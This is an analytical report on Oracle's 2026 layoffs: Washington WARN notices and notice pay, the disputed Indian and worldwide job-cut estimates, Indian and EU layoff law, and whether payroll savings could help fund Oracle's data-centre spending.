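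Lawyers have disagreed about whether the 50 jobs must all be at one site. The law firm Seyfarth wrote in *Workforce Reductions in Washington* (2026) that an employer may have to add up layoffs across several sites, because the state's definition of a mass layoff does not mention a single site. Seyfarth had earlier argued the opposite, because each notice must give the address of "the employment site". The Washington Employment Security Department also counts by site in its guidance, *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. The question matters to a company that cuts 30 jobs at each of two offices. With 359 cuts, Oracle would almost certainly have reached the threshold either way.

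The state law also generally bars employers from including anyone on paid family or medical leave in a mass layoff. Employees, their union or the state agency can sue within three years, and a court can make a losing employer pay the other side's legal fees. But a court cannot stop the layoff, and the agency says it would sue only rarely, against employers that repeatedly break the law. An employer that fails to notify the state can face a penalty of up to $500 a day, unless it pays its employees what it owes them within three weeks.

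Washington originally required employers to give each affected employee the names of everyone losing their job. The legislature removed that requirement on 17 March 2026, two weeks before Oracle's March notice. Employers must still give the state the employees' names and home addresses, but the amendment exempts this information from public disclosure. The public can download each notice with its job titles, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *Gov. Ferguson signs updated mass layoff notice requirements into law*.

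### From the last working day to the separation date

Washington law requires employers to wait 60 days after serving notice before carrying out a mass layoff. Oracle emailed its employees on Monday 14 September. If the count began the next day, the 60th day was Friday 13 November, the date Oracle gave the state. Oracle therefore gave the minimum notice, one or two days less than in its earlier large rounds of layoffs in Washington.

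Neither law requires people to work during the notice period. Oracle could end their access to its systems immediately, as long as it kept them employed until the 60 days were over. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, explains that the notice period runs to the date employment ends, not to the last day worked.

Oracle almost certainly paid these employees until 13 November, although it has not publicly confirmed this. J. J. Keller notes that employers that gave less than 60 days' notice have had to pay wages and benefits for the missing time. If Oracle had stopped paying the employees on 14 September, they could have argued that they were laid off that day without notice. Oracle would then have owed them up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, roughly what it had saved by not paying them.

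The former employee's complaint about severance in the March round supports this. The employee claimed that Oracle had counted notice pay toward severance, which implies that Oracle paid people during the notice period.

Oracle could not easily have offered severance in place of those wages. Washington law lets an employer that owes money for a missing notice period subtract wages and any voluntary, unconditional payments it was not legally required to make. Oracle's severance depended on a signed agreement, so it probably would not qualify. But the law does not require severance on top of notice, so these provisions alone would not stop Oracle from reducing severance by the amount of notice pay.

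Employees who found new work before 13 November may have lost some of the money. If someone receiving 60 days' pay instead of notice takes another job, the former employer can treat this as a resignation and stop paying, according to guidance for workers reproduced by J. J. Keller. An Oracle employee on $180,000 who started a new job 30 days early could lose about $14,800, though the new salary might well make up for it.

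### What Oracle told the state

KIRO 7's *Oracle laying off more than 350 employees in Seattle* (2026) reports that Oracle listed two Seattle workplaces in its notice, the Russell Investments Center at 1301 2nd Avenue and an office at 2025 5th Avenue. The 359 also include remote workers in Washington, some of whom may live far from Seattle, so the headline is a little too narrow in placing them all in Seattle.

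Oracle expected the layoffs to be permanent and said the Seattle sites were not closing. It also said the employees had no bumping rights, which are usually found in union contracts and let a worker with long service take a more junior colleague's job instead of being laid off.

Oracle gave the cause as "a reduction in force and other terminations". It had used the same words in March, according to Daily Sabah's *Oracle reportedly laying off thousands of workers*. "Reduction in force" means a layoff, and Oracle did not explain what the other terminations were. The state therefore learned no more about the company's motives from this wording than employees did from the email.

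The most informative part of the filing is Oracle's statement that the layoffs did not result from relocating or contracting out its operations or the affected positions, and that it did not expect the layoffs to lead to either. Washington requires every employer to address this point, so Oracle did not volunteer the statement as a defence against accusations of offshoring. But because the statement is in a legal notice, Oracle would be in an awkward position if it turned out to have moved these 359 positions to another country or given them to a contractor.

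The statement would still be true if Oracle divided the work among its remaining employees, automated it or dropped the projects, since none of these involves relocation or contracting out. Oracle could also hire people abroad for different jobs. State law does not require employers to say whether software will take over the work, so the notice provides no direct evidence for or against calling the layoffs "AI-driven", as Schlosser (2026) does in the headline *Oracle cuts 359 Washington jobs in latest AI-driven layoffs*.

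Schlosser, a reporter at the Seattle technology site GeekWire, found that the cuts fell heavily on technical engineering and management roles. According to KIRO 7, the job titles in the notice include software developers, software engineers, program managers and user experience design directors. User experience designers plan how people move through software, and design directors are senior designers, so the cuts also affected senior staff.

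For the March round, GeekWire's *Oracle cuts 491 jobs in Washington state as it embraces AI-led engineering* (2026) counted more than 230 software developers at various levels of seniority and another 48 employees with the title of software development, together more than half of the 491 jobs in that notice. The rest included senior directors, vice presidents, product managers, technical analysts and site reliability developers.

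Both notices list many engineering jobs partly because of the work Oracle does in Seattle. The company expanded there over the past decade to recruit local engineers as it competed with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. Worldwide, only about 30 percent of Oracle's staff work in research and development. Cutting every function at the same rate would therefore still affect many engineers in Seattle, and many more salespeople and consultants elsewhere.

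Job titles also reveal little about which products people worked on. A software developer in Seattle could have worked on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), a health-records system or an accounting application. Washington does not require employers to break the numbers down by division, so readers cannot tell from titles alone how many of the 359 jobs were in Oracle's growing cloud business and how many were in its older ones.

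### Adding up Oracle's Washington notices

The September cut was the fourth large one Oracle had reported to Washington state in 13 months. The 2025 dates and the March date come from the dataset of state records, and the September 2026 date is the day Oracle notified employees.

| Notice | Jobs | Employment due to end | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2025 | 161 | 13 October 2025 | 61 |
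| 2 September 2025 | 101 | 3 November 2025 | 62 |
| 1 October 2025 | 4 | 3 November 2025 | 33 |
| 31 March 2026 | 491, also listed as 475 | 1 June 2026 | 62 |
| 14 September 2026 | 359 | 13 November 2026 | 60 |

The four large notices, at the figures first reported, total 1,112 jobs, with 262 from 2025 and 850 from 2026. The total before the September round was 753, but Halverson (2026) counted 741 from state filings in a June Seattle Times article, *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year. It's Blaming AI*.

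Two entries in the state records account for the difference of 12. The first is the small notice of 1 October 2025, which adds four jobs. LayoffTracker's *Washington layoffs in 2025* also lists this notice, with the same end date as the 101 jobs from September, so Oracle was probably adding four people to a cut already under way. That would also explain why the notice came only 33 days before their employment ended. The second is the March notice, which the dataset gives as 475 jobs instead of 491. Halverson does not show the sum, but 161, 101, 4 and 475 add up to 741.

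Oracle seems to have revised the March figure from 491 to 475 after filing it. Daily Sabah reported 491 on the day of the notice, as did KIRO 7, citing the state agency. WARN Firehose's *Oracle Layoffs & WARN Notices*, a commercial tracker, has entries for both figures and includes both in its total of 2,207 Oracle jobs for 2026, so it appears to count most of the people in the March notice twice. The reason for the drop is not public. Some employees may have found other positions at Oracle, or the first list may have contained mistakes.

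With the lower March figure and the extra four jobs, Oracle's Washington layoffs total 1,100, including 834 in 2026. That is 12 fewer than 1,112, too small a difference to affect any conclusion about the layoffs.

The share of Oracle's local workforce that these jobs represent is harder to determine because the company doesn't publish a headcount for Seattle. GeekWire relied on LinkedIn, which showed more than 4,000 employees in the region when the first notice came out in August 2025. About three weeks later, GeekWire gave the figure as more than 3,800. Neither number is precise, since some people leave an old employer on their LinkedIn profiles for months. Measured against 4,000, the notices cover a little over a quarter of Oracle's jobs in the area before the cuts began.

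Oracle's Seattle workforce may not have shrunk by that much. In August 2025, the company was advertising 235 open positions in the city while cutting 161 jobs there.

The notices do not include resignations, retirements or dismissals for cause, because state law does not count them as employment losses. A Washington employee who accepted Oracle's October offer of six weeks' pay to leave voluntarily would therefore not be among the 359.

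Such a volunteer might also have trouble claiming unemployment benefits. Seyfarth explains that since June 2026, Washington has allowed people who volunteer for a layoff to claim them, but only if the employer announced the planned layoff in writing and invited volunteers. An offer of money to leave does not meet that condition on its own.

### The Seattle labour market

Many other technology companies were cutting jobs in Washington at the same time. *Seattle's smaller tech layoffs are adding up* (Clarridge, 2026), an Axios article published a week after the Oracle emails, reports at least 20 announced rounds of cuts affecting Seattle-area workers since the start of the year. Its largest totals are listed below.

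| Company | Washington jobs cut in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | nearly 2,200, plus 121 in a later round |
| Meta | 1,395 |
| Oracle | 850 in two rounds |
| Microsoft | 605 |
| Bungie | 292 |
| Expeditors | about 230 |
| Expedia | 162 |

Oracle ranks third on this list, ahead of Microsoft, although it employs far fewer people in the region than Microsoft or Amazon. From early August, Google, Salesforce, Zillow, TikTok, T-Mobile, Amazon, Qualtrics and Uber each announced between 52 and 121 job cuts, for a total of 685. Oracle's September round of 359 was more than half that total.

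Over a longer period, Washington had more technology layoffs than any state except California. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimated that more than 11,000 technology workers in Washington lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026 (cited in Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*).

These losses barely show in the total number of jobs. Clarridge reports that layoff notices in King County, which includes Seattle, and some other counties covered 9,027 workers from the start of 2026 to 18 August. Three quarters of them (6,766) worked in the information sector, which includes software, data hosting, telecommunications and media. Yet King County had only 800 fewer information jobs in July 2026 than a year before, and its total employment grew by 6,700.

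The two sets of figures differ mainly because the notices leave out hiring, though they also cover slightly different areas and periods. The 741 Oracle jobs that Halverson counted were all due to end between those two Julys, and they alone almost equal the net loss of 800. Other companies' layoffs were many times larger, so employers in the county must have hired many people to keep the net loss so low.

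Notices can also overstate the number of people who lose their jobs. Anneliese Vance-Sherman, Washington's chief labour economist, told Clarridge that the notices record planned layoffs, and that some workers find other positions or have not yet left. Oracle's lower March figure may be an example, though the revision was only 16 jobs out of 491, or about 3 percent.

The same caution applies to counting each notice as a separate round of layoffs. In early November the state published a notice for about 95 job cuts at Amazon. Bishop (2026) reported in *Filing* that they were part of retail layoffs Amazon had already announced.

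Even so, Vance-Sherman believes the industry has changed. After years of rapid growth, Washington's information sector lost jobs in 2022 and 2023 and has stayed roughly flat since. New hires now more or less replace the people who leave. Lisa Simon, the chief economist at Revelio Labs, told Nickelsburg that the fall in hiring matters more than the layoffs, which affect a tiny share of the labour market.

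Slow hiring makes the 60 days' notice less useful to the people Oracle laid off than it would have been during the boom. Hundreds of engineers and managers began looking for work in the same week, in a county where unemployment was 4.9 percent in July, compared with 4.5 percent statewide. Official payroll counts normally cover the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so employees whom Oracle paid until 13 November would still appear in November's job figures and drop out of December's.

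## The cuts in India and the unknown worldwide total

Oracle's layoff emails reached staff in India early on Tuesday 15 September, a day after the first ones went out in the United States. Published estimates of the Indian cuts range from 2,000 to 4,000 jobs, and estimates of the worldwide total from just over 3,000 to 10,000. Oracle confirmed none of them. *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026) describes the number only as undisclosed. The estimates come from unnamed people or have no stated source, and several date from two weeks before the emails.

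### How 3,000 became the figure for India

The figure of about 3,000 Indian jobs comes from The Economic Times, an Indian business daily, which had published it by 1 September. Other outlets repeated it that day with varying certainty. The New Indian Express' *Oracle layoffs, Microsoft PIPs* (2026) reported that about 3,000 positions "could be eliminated". The Week's *Oracle’s fresh layoffs could hit 3,000 Indians* (2026) gave "up to 3,000" and attributed the figure to industry estimates. But Chowdhury (2026), in *Oracle layoffs in India today?*, wrote that Oracle "is cutting" around 3,000 employees, as if the layoffs were under way.

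The evidence points to a single Indian round in September, although that wording, taken literally, could suggest two, on the 1st and the 15th. Kanchwala, in *Oracle To Face Fresh Round Of Layoffs This Month*, cited a Moneycontrol report that 1 September had been the first date to watch and that discussions inside Oracle had since pointed to 15 September. The Indian emails arrived on 15 September. The 3,000 was therefore most likely a forecast of the September round, which later articles reported as a count.

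Free Press Journal repeated the number about a week after the emails and again on 12 October in *AI Reshuffle* (2026), which put the Indian cuts at "as many as 3,000". That article describes the 6 a.m. emails of September, so it is not evidence of a further round in October.

Smaller cuts may have come first, though nobody has given a figure for them. The New Indian Express' *Oracle India layoffs may affect up to 2,500 employees* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who lost his job on 15 September as saying that layoffs had been going on for the past month.

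The same article has the only new estimates for India published after the emails arrived. Current and former employees told the newspaper that Oracle had laid off around 2,000 to 2,500 people there, while some employees put the number between 3,000 and 4,000. The higher range was for "the current job cut cycle", which could include cuts before or after 15 September, so the two ranges may be consistent.

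The lower range, 2,000 to 2,500, is the same as the one given for the March round in Telecom Live's *Oracle layoffs hit India as thousands cut in global workforce reduction*, apparently a repost of the newspaper's April article. This may be a coincidence, but some of the people interviewed in September could have been repeating a number they remembered from spring.

### The worldwide estimates

The highest worldwide estimate, 7,000 to 10,000 jobs, also predates the layoffs. Moneycontrol's Hindi edition (2026) published it on 1 September as a range circulating among employees. People Matters' *Oracle may cut up to 10,000 jobs globally* described it the same way in a summary of Moneycontrol's reporting. Two weeks later, The Pioneer's *Oracle begins fresh round of layoffs, India product engineering teams worst hit* (2026) called the figures "internal estimates", which could easily suggest that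 Oracle's management had produced them.

According to The Pioneer's round-up, Moneycontrol reported that Oracle's worldwide headcount fell by at least 5,000 to 6,000 over the weekend before the emails, and the magazine Business Today put the number of people affected so far at more than 3,000.

| Published | Area | Jobs | Source | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | India | about 3,000 | The Economic Times, cited by Chowdhury | none given |
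| 1 September | India | up to 3,000 | The Week | industry estimates |
| 1 September | India | 2,000–3,000 | Kanchwala | none given |
| 15 September | India | 2,000–2,500 | The New Indian Express | current and former employees |
| 15 September | India | 3,000–4,000 | The New Indian Express | some employees |
| 1 September | World | 7,000–8,000 | Kanchwala | none given |
| 1 September | World | 7,000–10,000 | Moneycontrol | estimates circulating among staff |
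| By 15 September | World | at least 5,000–6,000 | Moneycontrol, cited by The Pioneer | fall in headcount over a weekend |
| By 15 September | World | more than 3,000 | Business Today, cited by The Pioneer | none given |

The number 3,000 appears in this table for both India and the world, but these are separate claims. If both were exact, almost everyone laid off by 15 September would have been in India, which is unlikely given the cuts across the United States. Eurofound also recorded "more than 3,000" planned job losses worldwide for the September 2025 round, so anyone searching for Oracle's September layoffs can easily find the figure for the wrong year.

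### What each method misses

Employees who give reporters estimates usually know about one team and have heard the rest from colleagues. People Matters reported that managers also lacked a complete view of the scope and timing before the cuts. Employees' estimates can leave out whole countries, and a single rumour repeated by five outlets can look like five confirmations.

The weekend fall of 5,000 to 6,000 is the only worldwide figure that seems to be based on observation. The Pioneer does not explain how Moneycontrol's sources measured it. Employees of large companies can often see how many people are in the staff directory or a company-wide chat channel, and either number would drop as Oracle closed accounts.

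A directory count also drops when people resign, contractors finish or administrators clear out old accounts, so the drop can include people Oracle did not lay off. Resignations may have been unusually common, since former employees told The New Indian Express that colleagues were leaving for fear of layoffs. But the drop would miss anyone whose account was still open on Sunday night. That must have included some of the people who received emails on Monday and Tuesday, because they could still read their Oracle mail. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low, and there is no good way to correct it without knowing the method.

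A directory would also show the 359 people in Washington's notice as gone in September, two months before their separation date.

The total number of layoffs cannot be calculated from social media posts like those Millward reviewed, because nobody knows what share of the people laid off posted. Someone who posted on LinkedIn, Reddit and Blind may also be counted three times.

State filings avoid most of these problems, but they cover only jobs in that state, and scaling them up to a worldwide total does not work. In September 2025, Eurofound's worldwide total was about 30 times the 101 jobs in Oracle's Seattle notice. Applying that ratio to 359 would give roughly 10,700 jobs, just above Moneycontrol's range. But the ratio comes from a single round and would change if Seattle made up a larger or smaller share of the cuts in the next one.

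The estimate of about 8,000 jobs, based on the restructuring budget, also falls within Moneycontrol's range, but it is too uncertain to give that range much support.

Public trackers introduce another error when they mix changes in headcount with layoffs. Free Press Journal put Oracle at the top of a list of 2026's biggest technology layoffs, with about 21,000. That figure is the net fall in headcount for fiscal 2026, not the number of layoffs in calendar 2026. Adding 7,000 or 10,000 to it would combine a net change in headcount with a layoff count, and the total would span two calendar years.

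The worldwide total was probably several thousand. Moneycontrol's range would be 5 to 7 percent of the 141,000 people Oracle employed in May, which is plausible given that some teams expected double-digit cuts. But the range was a rumour from before the layoffs, and nothing published since has confirmed it.

### Which Indian jobs Oracle cut

Moneycontrol's sources said product engineering teams, which write and maintain Oracle's own software, lost the most jobs in India. Support and consulting lost relatively few, according to The Pioneer's summary. Free Press Journal's *Oracle India Cuts Jobs Again; Back-Office & Product Engineering Roles Worst Hit* repeats the claim about product engineering but also cites The Economic Times, which had found support, older database administration and back-office cloud work more exposed than specialised AI or product-development jobs.

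The two accounts conflict on support staff. The Economic Times may have been describing all the cuts since spring, while Moneycontrol was describing September alone. Or product engineering may have lost more people because it is a bigger group, while support lost a larger share of its staff. Neither outlet's figures, as other publications reported them, include a breakdown that would show whether either explanation is right.

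Oracle also controls Oracle Financial Services Software, which makes software for banks and is listed separately on India's stock exchanges. Moneycontrol reported that some senior employees in the company's global teams lost their jobs in September but that its Indian arm had no layoffs. Telecom Live's *Oracle layoffs deepen in India as AI bet falters* described cuts at the company at the start of April, as part of the March round. The annual report it must publish as a listed company may eventually show how many people left, but that would reveal little about the September round, which did not affect its Indian staff.

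A single former employee, who had left months earlier, told The New Indian Express that Oracle wanted to hire more contract staff in India and put the savings into AI and cloud infrastructure. If true, this would not contradict Oracle's statement to Washington state about contracting out, which covers only the positions in the Washington notice.

The Pioneer's article on the September layoffs also mentions that Oracle had withdrawn job offers to Indian students, but those withdrawals date from spring. Business Today (2026) reported them in mid-May, quoting a student who said Oracle had blamed internal restructuring and changes in hiring capacity. The students attended some of India's most selective engineering colleges, including the Indian Institutes of Technology in Delhi, Kanpur and Madras.

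Accounts of the number of offers differ. Outlook Business' *Oracle has reportedly revoked dozens of job offers* cites placement officials and campus sources who told The Economic Times that Oracle had made 25 to 35 offers across campuses, including internships and full-time jobs. SightsIn Plus' *Oracle Revokes Job Offers at Premier Engineering Institutes* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 50 withdrawn offers, which is impossible if the first figure covers every campus. The students had not started work, so they should not be counted as employees or as layoffs, but the withdrawals show that Oracle was cutting back on recruitment in India four months before the September round.

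### How many people Oracle employs in India

On 16 September, Free Press Journal, citing industry reports, estimated Oracle's remaining Indian workforce at 27,000. Most articles at the start of the month had given 30,000. The difference is exactly 3,000, so someone probably subtracted the forecast layoffs from the old headcount. If so, the lower figure is not evidence that 3,000 people left.

The starting figure of 30,000 is doubtful too. In April, Rediff's *What Oracle Layoffs Signal For Techies* (2026) put Oracle's Indian headcount at 50,000. Even if Oracle had then cut 12,000 jobs, the highest common estimate for the March round, 38,000 people would have remained, and another 8,000 would have had to leave by September to reach 30,000. A simpler explanation is that at least one of the headcounts is wrong. The headcount affects how severe the September cuts look, since 3,000 jobs are 10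 percent of a workforce of 30,000 but less than 8 percent of 38,000.

The March round also gives reason to be cautious about estimates from staff. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Corporation Fires Up To 30,000 Employees; India Layoffs Estimated At 12,000* attributed the 12,000 figure to "impacted employees". Company sources told Rediff that the real number was around 2,500 to 3,000, at most a quarter of that estimate. Angry employees had reason to believe the worst, but Oracle's sources had just as much reason to play the cuts down.

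The Indian severance terms make the figure of 12,000 less plausible. Rediff Money's *Oracle Layoffs: 12,000 Employees in India Affected* describes one month's notice pay, which suggests that most people would have left the payroll before Oracle counted its staff on 31 May. Unless Oracle hired many people in India, 12,000 departures there would account for that year's entire fall in its headcount outside the United States, even though it was also cutting jobs in Romania and elsewhere. The true Indian figure for March is probably between the two claims.

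### Why India has no public count

India's Industrial Relations Code, which Parliament passed in 2020 and the government brought into force on 21 November 2025, sets the rules on layoffs. It calls dismissing a worker for reasons other than misconduct "retrenchment". An employer that retrenches a worker with at least a year's service must give a month's written notice with reasons, or a month's wages instead. It must also pay compensation of 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service, and notify the government. For a private software company, this normally means the state government, such as Karnataka's for staff in Bengaluru. For each retrenched worker, the employer must also pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker.

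Notice to the government is the closest Indian equivalent of a WARN notice, but the Code does not require the government to publish it. Journalists in Bengaluru and Hyderabad had to rely on sources inside Oracle, while those in Seattle could read the number of jobs, the sites and the job titles within days.

The Code has stricter rules for factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers, which must get the government's permission before they retrench anyone. These rules do not cover an ordinary software office, however many people work there.

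Even the basic protections cover only a "worker", a category that includes people who do skilled, technical, operational or clerical work. It excludes people employed mainly as managers or administrators, and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month, which is a low threshold for the software industry. A full-time programmer has a good case for being a worker and a director who runs a team of programmers does not, but many jobs fall in between, and their status depends on what the person actually does. An employer could therefore lay off 3,000 people and legally report a smaller number to the state.

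Resignations can lower the official number further, because a worker who leaves voluntarily has not been retrenched. In the March round, according to Rediff Money, Oracle offered its Indian package only to people who resigned "voluntarily and amicably". The package was 15 days' salary for each year of service, a month's notice pay and an extra two months' salary. It also included the usual payments for unused leave and gratuity, a lump sum that Indian employers owe to long-serving staff.

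An employee with six years at Oracle would receive about three months' salary as the service payment and another two as the top-up, or five months in total before notice pay. Oracle's American formula gives nine or ten weeks for the same service, depending on whether its first four weeks already cover the first year. But the Code already guarantees a retrenched worker the same service payment and month's notice, so an employee it covers gained only the two extra months by resigning. Oracle gained a resignation letter, which makes a later legal challenge harder and may remove the duty to notify the state.

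It is unclear whether Oracle used the same arrangement in September. The published severance documents for that round cover the United States, and Free Press Journal described Indian terms only for earlier rounds.

The All India IT and ITES Employees' Union, which represents technology and outsourcing workers, has criticised the pace and manner of Oracle's layoffs. Before the September round, according to Free Press Journal, employee groups including the union alleged that Oracle was using restructuring to justify job losses despite strong quarterly results. Neither that article nor The New Indian Express's report mentions a response from India's labour ministry or any state government.

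### What European notices reveal

European Union law gives the authorities more information than Indian law does, though the public does not always see it. Besides the notice and waiting period described earlier, employers must consult workers' representatives on ways to avoid or reduce the redundancies, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts*. This duty applies only above certain thresholds. In Ireland, an employer must notify the Department of Enterprise when it proposes thirty or more redundancies, according to RTÉ's *Job cut fears at Irish base of US tech company Oracle*. Oracle could therefore cut a smaller group there without notifying the department.

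The department confirmed receiving such a notification from Oracle in September 2025 and another in April 2026, but did not say how many jobs were at risk. RTÉ's *Fears for 150 Irish-based jobs at Oracle* gave an April figure of around 150, which the broadcaster understood from other sources. A legal duty to notify therefore does not guarantee a public number, even where the government readily confirms that it received a notice.

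On 7 October, The Irish Times' *Oracle to cut another 70 jobs in Ireland in AI cost-cutting push* (2026) reported the 70 further cuts, on top of around 150 Irish jobs lost earlier in 2026. That would bring the year's total to about 220. The 70 cuts may be the Irish part of the September round, delayed by consultation rules, or they may be a separate decision.

Romania has the most detailed European record. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026) lists about 526 planned dismissals across four Oracle companies, two of them in the sovereign-cloud business. Employees were to receive two months of "garden leave" (pay without work) and up to 12 months' salary in severance. Stanciuc puts Oracle's Romanian workforce at about 4,000, so the company planned to cut roughly one job in eight. However, HRD's *Oracle job cuts hit Romania again as AI restructuring widens* notes that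 Oracle had not publicly confirmed the number of dismissals.

Oracle announced the Romanian cuts on 25 June, and Eurofound expected them to finish on 30 September. A tally based on when people left could wrongly include them in the September round. The 404 Romanian jobs cut the year before could also be miscounted. Eurofound dates their announcement to December 2025, but its worldwide entry for September 2025 already includes 404 jobs in Romania, so adding the two entries would count them twice.

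## How data-centre spending bears on the cuts

Many analysts and reporters say Oracle's layoffs are meant to help pay for AI data centres. Oracle needs the money, because in fiscal 2026 it spent $23.7 billion more on data centres and other long-lived assets than its operations brought in. But the layoffs save little compared with construction costs. On a rough estimate, cutting 8,000 jobs would save about $1.3 billion a year, enough to cover four days of capital expenditure at the summer 2026 rate. The savings matter more for paying interest and supporting Oracle's credit rating.

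### What Oracle spends and where the money comes from

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure, and the company can use it for dividends or debt repayment. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | June–August 2025 | June–August 2026 |
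|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.4bn | $67.4bn | $14.9bn | $19.3bn |
| Operating cash flow | $20.8bn | $32.0bn | $8.1bn | $23.1bn |
| Capital expenditure | $21.2bn | $55.7bn | $8.5bn | $28.5bn |
| Free cash flow | −$0.4bn | −$23.7bn | −$0.4bn | −$5.4bn |

The yearly figures come from Oracle's annual report, and the latest quarter's capital expenditure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Oracle spent $1.47 on long-lived assets that quarter for every dollar of revenue. It also tends to spend more than it forecasts. In March 2026, Oracle (2026) still expected capital expenditure of $50 billion for the fiscal year ending in May, but the final figure was $55.7 billion.

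Oracle plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027. FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, a digest of company results, puts the net figure at $70 billion, with customer prepayments covering the other $20 billion to $25 billion. Oracle spent about 30 percent of the total in the first quarter. To stay within the plan, it would have to slow down to $21 billion or $22 billion in each remaining quarter.

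Oracle has covered the gap mostly with debt. It issued $43 billion of bonds in fiscal 2026 and raised another $5 billion from preferred shares that will convert into ordinary ones. Over the year, its borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion and its interest bill rose by $1 billion to $4.6 billion. In its June results release, Oracle (2026) said it expected to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027, half of it by selling new shares.

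Oracle must also pay rent on data centres. In March, Gerut (2026) reported in *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* that Oracle had committed to $248 billion of future leases that were not yet on its balance sheet. Oracle pays rent on operating leases out of operating cash flow, as it does salaries, and does not count it as capital expenditure.

### How a smaller payroll helps a borrower

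Each dollar Oracle saves on salaries adds a dollar to its operating cash flow before tax. The annual report lists employee costs first among the main uses of that cash, followed by data-centre leases and power, taxes and interest. Oracle can cut payroll within months, but it cannot quickly reduce its rent or the interest on bonds it has sold.

Lenders care about payroll savings because they compare a company's debt with its earnings. At the end of fiscal 2026, Oracle's borrowings were about 4.5 times that year's adjusted operating income, up from 3.7 times a year earlier. At the 2026 ratio, lasting payroll savings of $1 billion a year would let Oracle borrow another $4.5 billion without raising the ratio. Rating agencies use more elaborate measures, but higher earnings improve most of them.

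Oracle's credit rating is close to "junk", the grades that many funds are not allowed to buy. Moody's rated it Baa2, two notches above junk, in March, according to Gerut. Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* that S&P cut its rating to one notch above junk in July. Another downgrade by S&P would probably make new debt more expensive and reduce the number of willing lenders.

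### The TD Cowen estimate

The best-known figures on cutting jobs to pay for data centres come from the investment bank TD Cowen, whose forecast of 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts at Oracle circulated before the March round. *Oracle May Cut 30k Jobs and Sell Cerner* (Pennic, 2026) had described the bank's note by 30 January. In the note, TD Cowen discussed several ways for Oracle to finance its data centres, including the layoffs and a sale of its health-records business. The bank estimated that Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI would require $156 billion of capital spending, or 52 cents for every dollar of revenue.

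According to BenefitsPRO's *Oracle's potential mass layoff signals an AI trade-off* (2026), TD Cowen expected the job cuts to generate $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. If this were a yearly saving, it would equal about a tenth of the capital plan for fiscal 2027. Severance would reduce the saving at first. At $88,000 a job, the rough average for fiscal 2026, laying off 20,000 to 30,000 people would cost $1.8 billion to $2.6 billion, leaving $6.2 billion to $7.4 billion in the first year, or 7 to 8 percent of the plan.

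Even this is probably too generous. Saving $8 billion a year by cutting 20,000 jobs would mean saving $400,000 per job, and saving $10 billion by cutting 30,000 would mean $333,000. Oracle's total operating expenses in fiscal 2026 were about $309,000 per employee, including electricity, depreciation of data-centre equipment and severance. TD Cowen may have added up several years of savings or included costs other than pay. BenefitsPRO and Capacity both reported the same range, but neither gives the period it covers.

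Oracle's research budget allows a more realistic estimate. Excluding share awards, which use no cash, Oracle spent about $7.5 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026. It employed an average of about 46,500 people in research and development, so spending averaged roughly $160,000 per person. Some of that money went on computer equipment. Pay also varies widely between countries, so an engineer in Seattle probably costs Oracle more than the average and one in Bengaluru much less.

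| Job cuts | Yearly saving at $160,000 each | One-off severance at $88,000 each | First-year saving after severance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 (Washington notice) | $57 million | $32 million | $26 million |
| 8,000 (estimate from the $700 million increase) | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 20,000 (TD Cowen, low) | $3.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 30,000 (TD Cowen, high) | $4.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.2 billion |

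On these figures, even 30,000 layoffs would save the equivalent of only about 5 percent of the year's capital plan, and about half that in the first year. Oracle exceeded its March spending forecast by $5.7 billion, which is more than cutting 30,000 jobs would save in a year. The first-year figures are somewhat high because they assume savings start on the first day and ignore pay during notice periods.

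Most of the savings had yet to appear in the fiscal 2026 accounts. Oracle's expenses for research, sales, administration and services rose by a total of $88 million that year, because higher research costs outweighed a $320 million fall in sales and marketing expenses. Many of the people laid off in March were still on the payroll until about the end of the fiscal year, so Oracle could not get the full benefit of those cuts until fiscal 2027. Pay rises may also have hidden some earlier savings.

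Comparing a yearly saving with construction costs understates the saving's value, because Oracle builds a data centre once but would have paid the salaries every year. The $43 billion of fixed-rate bonds Oracle sold in fiscal 2026 carry an average interest rate of about 5.6 percent. The interest costs about $2.4 billion a year, as much as employing 15,000 people at $160,000 each. A saving of $1.3 billion a year would pay the interest on about $23 billion of such debt.

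Savings from the layoffs could therefore cover a useful share of Oracle's borrowing costs, but they could never pay for the data centres, and Oracle would still have to repay the debt.

### Why Oracle was not short of cash in September

FOX 4's *Oracle expected to slash thousands of jobs*, published before the March round, cites Bloomberg in linking the planned cuts to a cash crunch, and TD Cowen's finding that several American banks had scaled back their lending for Oracle's data centres. By September, Oracle had plenty of cash for its immediate needs. It had ended May with $31.9 billion in cash and securities, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Over the summer it sold $20 billion of new shares, nearly four times that quarter's negative free cash flow.

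Oracle also kept paying its dividend, which cost $5.8 billion in fiscal 2026. Suspending it would have saved more each year than 30,000 layoffs, with no severance to pay. Oracle had a reason to look for savings elsewhere first, since a suspension might have driven away the shareholders to whom it was selling stock, but cutting jobs while keeping the dividend was still a choice.

Oracle's business was also growing quickly. In the quarter before the September round, its revenue rose 30 percent and its operating income rose 57 percent, to $6.7 billion (Oracle, 2026). Lower restructuring and related expenses accounted for about an eighth of the increase in operating income. Without them, operating income would still have grown faster than revenue.

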